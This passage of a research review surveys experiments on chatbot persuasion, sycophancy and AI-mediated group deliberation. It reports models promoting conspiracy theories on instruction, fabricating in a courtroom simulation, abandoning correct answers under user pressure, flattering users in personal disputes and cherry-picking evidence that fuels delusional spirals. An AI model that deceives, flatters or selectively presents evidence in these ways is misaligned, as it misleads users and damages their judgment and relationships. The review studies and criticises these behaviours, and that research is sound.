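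A company's stated aims were a poor guide to how its model behaved. xAI says it is building a truth-seeking AI, and Anthropic presents itself as the careful competitor, yet Grok promoted theories in 94% of conversations and Claude in 97%. This was one unusual test, so it is weak evidence of how either model answers ordinary questions. But it shows that a leading developer could make its model resist instructions to promote such theories, and that three leading developers hadn't.

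Costello and colleagues also asked participants in this experiment to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to post it. After the chatbots argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After the chatbots argued for a theory, the share willing to post in favour of it rose by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant. It did not clearly change with Gemini, and it fell with GPT-5.2.

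False arguments changed what people privately believed much more than what they were willing to say publicly, perhaps because people worry about their reputations when they share something doubtful. The posts were imaginary, because the researchers thought it unethical to get people to publish conspiracy theories. If real posting works the same way, AI-made falsehoods would spread less easily from person to person than corrections.

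### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Most political questions have no agreed answer, but the factual claims people make about them can still be true or false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 British political issues in conversations with 76,977 people. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 of the models' claims.

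The researchers tried eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective was supplying lots of facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring arguments to personal information about the listener, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

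A model's post-training affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which OpenAI had post-trained differently, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to choose the best of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o.

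The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The newer of two versions of GPT-4o was more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to concentrate on facts and evidence, that share fell from 78% to 62%. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the two versions or whether it intended either effect. A company could make its model more persuasive and less accurate without meaning to.

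Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. The persuasive effect would be 15.9 points instead of the average 9.4. The AI would make 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. It would therefore make roughly three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

The inaccurate claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccurate claims more likely arose because a model that has to produce many relevant facts runs out of good ones. In the courtroom simulation, by contrast, fabrication was among the tactics that worked.

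### AI against champion debaters

If a chatbot persuades by producing many relevant claims, it should be more persuasive than people who type slowly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with an audience of 6,923 people. In the first three, people discussed a British policy by text with a persuader, without being told whether it was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

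| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control chat | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's lead of a few points is easier to interpret among people who initially opposed the policy. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the type of persuader.

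For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions using a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's opinion, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and message length. It had normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The limits also made its messages shorter and the wait longer, so the test can't fully separate the effects of these changes from the effect of fewer claims. But the participants' ratings suggest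 that the AI lost its lead because it gave less information. They lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned about twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

At equal length and speed, the AI was about as good as a well-prepared champion. Its advantage was volume, which either side of an argument can use. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims is more than two a minute, faster than anyone can check them. Participants also didn't notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

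In the last of the four experiments, the AI tried to persuade people to give money to charity rather than to agree with a position. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a control chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The money was real, but the sums were very small and came from a bonus that participants had only just received.

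### How long the effects last, and what paid conversations leave out

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

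In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The fall in conspiracy beliefs seems to have lasted better, perhaps because people who hear a good rebuttal of an old conspiracy theory seldom hear a good defence of it later, whereas they keep hearing arguments about immigration and taxes. Nobody knows how long a false belief created by an AI would last without a correction, because Costello and colleagues immediately corrected the ones in their study.

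The participants were also paid to be there. In everyday life, people can close the chat, and few will spend 14 minutes discussing housing policy with a campaign's chatbot. For mass persuasion, a message's reach often matters more than how convincing it is. Debunking chatbots face the same limit. Commenting on the 2024 study in the NZ Herald article, the researchers Bence Bago and Jean-François Bonnefon say that an important difficulty is getting committed believers to talk to one at all.

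Other differences could make the effects larger or smaller. The debaters were strangers to their audience, so the results don't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a friend, a family doctor or a trusted local politician. All the exchanges were in writing, and people may be more persuasive face to face. Each participant heard only one side, while in an election they would hear several. But many people now talk to the same assistant every day, and nobody has tested whether small effects build up over hundreds of conversations. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

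These experiments are good evidence of what a chatbot can do once it has someone's attention. But we can't use them to predict how much it will change public opinion, because that depends on who uses it, whom it reaches and what it replaces. A misleading chatbot that replaces an equally misleading leaflet may not leave voters much worse informed.

### Where an advantage for truth could come from

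Persuasion could favour the truth if listeners noticed when they were being told something false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with puzzles about science, logic and probability. Participants answered 30 puzzles and then discussed five of them with an adviser, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer. In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

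When participants were initially unsure of their answer, GPT-4.5 persuaded them 76% of the time if it was right and 82% of the time if it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a later experiment, participants were initially about 90% sure, and right answers persuaded them more often than wrong ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with right answers and 63% with wrong ones, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. Being right appears to have helped the AI less than it helped the humans, but the experiment was too small to be certain.

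Human advisers did worst, at 26%, when they had to defend a wrong answer that they had rejected themselves. So truth's advantage in ordinary conversation may come partly from people's difficulty in arguing convincingly for something they don't believe. An AI may not have this difficulty. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also suggests this. In a quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people with a financial incentive, for both right and wrong answers. It therefore raised or lowered quiz-takers' accuracy depending on which answer it argued for.

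Feedback helps listeners much more than scepticism does. Jones and colleagues compared an adviser that had always been right with one that had always been wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, although the instructions had warned them that the adviser could be wrong. The two-company market also depended on people finding out who was right, which often never happens with political, historical and personal questions.

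The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the truth-constrained GPT-4o show that a company can give truth an advantage, and the constraint only slightly reduced GPT-4o's ability to argue against false theories. It is less clear whether competition pushes companies to do this. In the first two conspiracy experiments, people gave better ratings to the chatbot that was misleading them, so a company that relied on those ratings would have no reason to stop it. A company that sells persuasion to advertisers or campaigns would have an incentive to tolerate inaccuracy, because the most persuasive settings were also the less accurate ones.

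One company's restraint also doesn't bind anyone else. The small Llama model that matched GPT-4o can run on a laptop, and whoever downloads it can use it to argue for whatever they choose. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the debating experiments, doesn't let its researchers share most of the transcripts, partly because people could use them to train more persuasive models.

A truth constraint also requires someone to decide what is true. Checking single claims is fairly uncontroversial, but it still allows an AI to mislead people with true statements. Preventing that means judging whole conclusions, as GPT-5.2 did when it argued against theories it was told to promote. This works well for chemtrails, but some conspiracies are real, and some of the participants' theories, such as that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, are still in dispute. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even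 if every campaign had equal access to the best AI, the companies that build it could skew the debate by choosing which positions it will argue for. Whoever makes AI favour the truth therefore also gains power over public debate, which is a reason to let outsiders examine how they make these decisions.

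## Experiments on sycophancy and what users reward

In the persuasion experiments, the AI argued for a particular position, whereas a sycophantic assistant supports whatever the user already believes. Two people in a quarrel can therefore each come away thinking a neutral party agreed with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini judged 1,591 conflicts from both sides, and in a quarter of them it told each party they weren't in the wrong. Agreement is sometimes warranted, so researchers measuring sycophancy need to know whether the user is right, which is much harder to establish in a family quarrel than on a quiz question.

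### Where it enters a model

People usually blame sycophancy on post-training, because a model rewarded for approval learns to seek it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 versions of five freely downloadable model families, from base models to finished assistants. They asked multiple-choice questions, added remarks such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much each remark changed the probability of each answer. They found two behaviours with different origins.

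A claim that comes with a question already influences a base model's answer, and a professor's claim has more influence than one from a stranger who usually gets things wrong. Much of the effect doesn't require a claim, since merely mentioning an option makes a model more likely to choose it.

Post-training causes most of models' tendency to back down when a user objects. Yao and colleagues replied to models' correct answers by saying they didn't think that was right and asking if the model was sure. Base models usually kept their answer. Post-trained models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. They also switched to a particular wrong answer 61% to 100% of the time when the user suggested it after they had answered, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came with the question.

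Counting how often a model changes its answer can make the model look more independent than it is. Suppose a base model favours the right answer by 4 to 1, and a user's remark multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by five. The model now favours the wrong answer by 5 to 4, so it switches. If post-training has raised the model's initial odds to 50 to 1, the same remark lowers them to 10 to 1 and the model keeps its answer, although it gave the remark just as much weight. Such high confidence also makes the model less likely to change a wrong answer when a user corrects it.

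Developers' training choices affect how readily a model backs down. In one model family, the tendency to back down was strongest after the model had learned from example answers, and training on preferences then reduced it. In another family, it grew at every stage of training. The models were small and answered with a single letter, so the results may not carry over to large models that reason before they answer.

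Users' preferences are also a less consistent cause of sycophancy than the usual explanation suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta, which itself makes AI models, examined three collections of human choices between answers. In all three, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, but annotators in a project designed to collect diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company can therefore reduce the pressure towards sycophancy by choosing whom it asks and how.

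Personalisation also increases sycophancy. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Personalisation is an obvious way for companies to compete, so this effect could matter more as they add such features.

### Eleven models and human advisers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people who give advice. They took 3,027 personal questions that either a professional columnist or a popular Reddit comment had answered, and checked how often each reply approved of what the asker had done or planned to do. An appendix to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title gives the counts, from which these shares follow:

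| Adviser | Approved | Disapproved | Took no clear side | Approval among replies that took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 2% | 58% | 94% |

The researchers report the figures in the last column, which don't show how often the models avoided taking a side. The models differed from people most consistently in how rarely they told anyone they were wrong. People did so in 19% of replies, and none of the 11 models did so in more than about 7%.

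On these personal questions, the models approved in about 87% of the replies that took a side and people in 39%. The models therefore approved more than twice as often, a gap of 48 percentage points. The study's best-known number, 49, appears to be an average of this gap and the results of two other tests, but it is easy to misread as a relative increase. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says that a model is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view, and the paper's own wording encourages that reading.

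One of those tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided against the poster, so the human rate of siding with the poster was 0% by design, and any disagreement with the forum counted as sycophancy. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. An adviser that gets half of the clear cases wrong still isn't much use to someone who wants to know if they should apologise.

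The other test used 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, dishonest or irresponsible, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and had no human comparison. The models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a side, ranging from 22% for a Qwen model and 25% for Gemini to 71% for DeepSeek. Companies in the same market were evidently producing very different models, most of which they have since replaced.

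### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their past to a version of GPT-4o and discussed it for eight rounds. For half of them, the model treated their behaviour as justified. These participants rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other half did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. Overall, participants admitted fault or apologised in 50% of their messages to the other person after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

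However, the critical model was instructed to view the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral comparison, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. The conflicts people recalled were also ambiguous, so some of those who became surer that they were right may have been right.

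Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral AI did. This suggests that criticism caused a good part of the effect in the earlier experiments, though the two studies measured somewhat different things.

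Their main experiment assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. The sycophantic group reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They didn't spend less time with other people, and they didn't become surer of their views than the neutral group.

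Politics may be different. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people. They found that short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People also rated themselves further above average in intelligence and empathy after talking to the sycophantic one. They enjoyed the conversations because they felt validated, but it was hearing one-sided facts that changed their attitudes. So an assistant could, in principle, be warm towards its users and still tell them about the evidence against their views.

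### Why agreement misleads even a careful reasoner

Suppose someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. Their assistant shows them five true pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in favour of the claim. The odds rise from 1:1 to 32:1, a probability of about 97%. But the assistant has left out five other true pieces of evidence that each halve the odds. With all ten, the person would be back at 50%. They did the arithmetic correctly and believed nothing false, but they treated selected evidence as a fair sample. If the assistant could have found five supporting items whether or not the claim was true, seeing them should hardly have changed the person's mind.

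*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. An unbiased assistant draws its examples from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws them from the world as it would be if the user were right. Batista and Griffiths prove that users who reason perfectly, except that they don't know this, each become more certain but on average get no closer to the truth. If 60% of a population start out favouring the right answer, 60% will end up sure of it and 40% sure of something false. Such a society would be no better informed, and its members would find it harder to change their minds.

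Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. An AI gave them new examples over three rounds. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" would learn nothing from 8, 10, 12, but 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess was wrong.

| How the AI chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
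|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 with no instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses, and it didn't have to say anything false to do so. The puzzle took about five minutes and nobody cared much about the answer, so it is only a weak guide to how people reason about vaccines or their marriages. People who received random examples were also more likely to drop out before giving a final confidence rating.

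Researchers at MIT and the University of Washington simulated much longer conversations. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a user who starts at 50% on some question and updates exactly as probability theory requires. In each of 100 rounds, the following happens:

1. The user voices an opinion, which is more likely to be the false one the more the user believes it.
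2. The chatbot looks at two new facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and may invent it.
4. The user, who assumes that the chatbot is impartial, updates their belief.

Chandra and colleagues counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Reaching that level of certainty takes twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. With an always sycophantic one, it happened in half of the conversations, because the user's first opinion determined which way their belief moved. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply out of ten measurably raised the rate.

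Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced the danger but didn't remove it. If the user voices the false opinion, an always-sycophantic chatbot can support it whenever at least one of the two facts is misleading, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²) even though only 40% of all facts are misleading. Once the user's confidence in the truth drops below about 29%, the next fact is more likely to mislead than to help. The truth-constrained GPT-4o had the same weakness when it promoted conspiracy theories with accurate statements.

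Warning users helped more than people's poor record at spotting false claims would suggest. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to work out how much, were deluded far less often than unwarned users. When the chatbot flattered them most of the time, they noticed and stopped relying on it. Occasional flattery was harder to notice and still did some harm. A chatbot that selectively presented true facts was more dangerous to warned users than one that made things up, because selection is harder to detect.

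The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or search engine, so we can't use the model to estimate how often real people spiral into delusion. It does show that people can spiral without being careless or irrational. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases that a support group has documented, including those of two men who continued to spiral even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

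### Does flattery pay?

Several of these experiments support the idea that people return to an assistant that flatters them, which would give a company that maximises return visits a financial incentive to flatter. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to use the model again. Rathje and colleagues' participants chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. They also thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so they would have little reason to look for a more accurate product.

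But most people would rather not return to someone who calls them morally unacceptable, so a better test includes a milder alternative. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels, and choose which one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. Nearly half of these users preferred one of the less flattering AIs, which is a large market for a company willing to serve it.

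In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer:

| Version | Correct after repeated pressure |
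|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

People found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They gave it 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. The ordinary version was already quite agreeable, and the two sycophantic versions were much less accurate without scoring detectably better. A company in that position has no commercial reason to make its model more sycophantic, but it might lose some goodwill by making it less so.

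People may have disliked being contradicted by the accurate version, or only the way it contradicted them. It isn't clear which, because the instructions changed both its opinions and its manner. If manner was the problem, a company could fix it without giving up accuracy. Rathje and colleagues give some reason for hope, because they separated enjoyment from one-sided facts.

People say they value accuracy when asked, and they act on that preference when they can see the results, as the puzzle-solvers did in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

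None of these experiments measured whether people return voluntarily. People who say they intend to return, minutes after a pleasant conversation, may not do so. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, more so with the sycophantic AI, but the researchers had scheduled the conversations. In the policy discussions, people exchanged about as many messages with the accurate version as with the flattering ones, so there was no sign that flattery kept them talking longer.

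The assistant that users like most at first may not be the one they keep using. In an invented example, a flattering assistant keeps 97% of its users in the first month but only 93% in each later month, as some of them discover that its advice was bad. An accurate one keeps 95% every month. A one-month A/B test would favour the flattering assistant, but after a year the flattering assistant would have 44% of its original users and the accurate one 54%. A company that tests new models for only a few weeks could therefore choose flattery against its own interests. The public backlash against OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025 suggests that obvious flattery can also put users off quickly.

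Bad advice may not drive users away if they never discover that it was bad. Someone whom an assistant talked out of apologising to a sister may notice only that she has stopped calling, and keep using the assistant. If flattery also makes other people's company slightly less satisfying, as the three-week experiment suggests, it could keep customers even when the advice is bad. To find out whether flattery keeps more users than bad advice drives away, researchers would have to give real users more and less flattering versions of an assistant for many months, let them leave whenever they liked, and check how the advice turned out. AI companies are in the best position to run that experiment.

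## Experiments with AI that helps groups reach decisions

An AI mediator reads the views of a group and drafts statements that the members might jointly endorse. An assistant that hears only one side of a quarrel can please its user just by agreeing. This works less well for a mediator, which has to satisfy both sides at once, because whatever flatters one side will probably annoy the other.

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with the machine involving 5,734 adults in the UK. The experiments were mainly meant to test whether it could find wording that people who disagree would all accept, which is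 only one part of making a good decision together.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The machine consists of two language models. One writes candidate statements, and the other predicts how each member of the group would rank them, given what that person has written. Groups usually had five members. A round on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, took about 15 minutes:

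1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, about 65 words on average.
2. The first model drafts many candidate statements.
3. The second model predicts each member's ranking of the candidates. The machine combines these rankings as if in an election and shows the group the statements that do best.
4. The members rank those statements themselves, and the winner becomes the group's draft.
5. Each member privately writes a critique of the draft.
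6. The machine writes revised statements in the light of the critiques, and the members rank these too.
7. The members choose between the draft and the winning revision.

The election counts every member's ranking equally. A statement wins if it beats every other one head to head, and near copies of a statement don't split its vote. Members preferred the revision to the draft in about two thirds of cases. Members never talk to one another, which protects them from social pressure but also means they can't ask each other questions.

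DeepMind trained both models on data from earlier participants. Both were versions of Chinchilla, an old and fairly small model, yet they seemed to do this job better than the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro did with instructions alone. So much of the machine's skill comes from learning what people endorse.

### What happened in the groups

To compare the machine with people, the researchers set up 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. The mediators received some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. This lead is modest, and the experiment included no professional mediators.

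The machine's statements were longer than the mediators' (126 words against 105), but members still agreed with them more when the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine took seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes.

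Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. When one person's switch turns a three-to-two split into four to one, the score rises by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one such switch for every five groups.

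In another 75 groups, members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their scores didn't change, so learning what the others thought evidently wasn't enough. But the mediator may not need to be an AI, because opinions converged similarly in rounds where a human mediator's statement won.

A mediator could reduce division just by siding with the majority. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used software that places a text on a scale between the two sides of a question, and estimated how much weight each group statement gave to the minority. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first drafts gave them a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, this rose to 0.36, which was more than their share of the group. People's opinions still drifted towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

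Most participants came from an online recruitment site. Another 200, chosen to represent the UK population, took part in a virtual citizens' assembly over three weeks in 2023. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements from the machine had caused the shifts. But all the groups used the machine, and none heard from experts, as members of a citizens' assembly normally would. This makes it hard to know whether the new opinions were better informed than the old ones.

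### From five people to thousands

The United States spent 20 years consulting the public about how to allocate donated kidneys. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes this as deliberation that worked well but took too long, and considers whether the Habermas Machine could make large consultations faster. A human mediator can compete with the machine in a group of five, but nobody can combine a thousand opinions by hand. The number of opinions also makes it hard to check how the machine has combined them, or whether it has invented some.

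One proposal is to build agreement in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and an AI would draft a statement for each table. It would then look for common ground among the tables, drafting one statement for each cluster of ten tables and a final one for all ten clusters. Residents could inspect all 111 statements. Nobody yet knows how well this would work in practice.

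Other weaknesses could affect groups of any size. The machine may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, and its simulated election would then miscount their votes. The machine also relies on everybody being sincere, but people with a lot at stake might exaggerate their views to pull the compromise towards them.

Even with an AI mediator, people have to find time to write and vote. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate in people's place. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges its notes are good enough. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the proposed group statements and can propose one of its own. The user can change any of this later, and a weekly email points out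 the contribution most likely to misrepresent them.

The site has had 159 agents and 140 debates, and the agents' opinions were suspiciously similar. On a measure where 1 means that two texts are as similar as possible, opinions that agents wrote from their notes scored 0.745 on average. Opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic scored 0.649, though there were only 33. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive, so the opinions may have reflected the language model's usual output on a topic rather than the user's view. The 101 voters who all consult the same assistant have a similar problem, but here the users may also not know what opinions their agents gave for them.

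Only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked.

### Agreement that decides nothing

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the Habermas Machine overemphasises agreement and reduces people's role to writing and rating opinions. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises a related criticism by Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself didn't argue that deliberation should aim at consensus. People who reason well together question one another's reasons and sometimes find that they disagree about something more basic than they had realised, but a group can endorse a statement without doing any of this.

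A system that selects statements for endorsement may also produce wording that commits nobody to anything. Suppose five people disagree about how their town should pay for night buses. Two want higher fares, two want a local tax, and one wants to cut the roads budget. A fourth statement says only that the town needs good night buses and should fund them fairly. Everybody ranks their own plan first and this statement second. It beats higher fares by three votes to two, the tax by three to two, and the cut by four to one. It therefore wins under the kind of voting rule the Habermas Machine uses, but the group still hasn't decided who will pay.

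Low and colleagues looked for this problem in ten of Habermolt's debates. They compared ways of producing a group statement and had two AI models judge the results. The judges estimated how often users would prefer each statement to an ordinary one written by a single model. They also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

| How the statement came about | Preferred to the ordinary statement (GPT-5.4-mini / Claude Haiku 4.5) | Actionability (GPT-5.4-mini / Claude Haiku 4.5) |
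|---|---|---|
| Agents proposed statements and voted | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model wrote it, with instructions to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Both judges rated the agents' statements as more representative but vaguer. By GPT-5.4-mini's estimate, a specific statement would lose a great deal of support, but by Claude's it would lose very little. The experiment had only ten debates and no human judges, so the results are weak evidence that a group has to choose between agreement and substance.

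*Agora* (2026) describes software that teaches people to find consensus by practising with AI personas. Participants who used the full version wrote better consensus statements than a control group, but the two groups' statements had similar levels of predicted support, so here too popularity was a poor guide to quality.

The Habermas Machine's designers reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. It can set out where members agree and where they still differ, and people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues add that such a statement could provide the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. They don't intend the machine to produce binding policies on its own. They also concede that seeking endorsement in very large groups might lead to short, bland statements, although their small groups produced informative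 ones.

This is a good reply as long as somebody continues the discussion. If everybody in the town wants night buses, people can move on to arguing about who should pay. But an official could also quote the bland statement as the public's decision and then decide alone whether to use the tax or the fares. As a partial remedy, Zaghouani suggests that every statement list the conflicts it leaves unresolved and that participants be allowed to challenge any clause that misrepresents them.

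### Did the groups decide well?

The experiments with the Habermas Machine measured endorsement, clarity and division, but not whether the groups reached good decisions. Its designers deliberately chose not to address the quality of participants' information. The system doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group can receive a fair, well-written summary that repeats its mistakes.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) came closer to measuring the quality of a decision. In the experiment, 164 people played an online seller in a dispute about a basketball jersey, and GPT-4o played the buyer. The two sides had to agree on a refund, what to do about two hostile reviews, and whether either side would apologize. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had no mediator.

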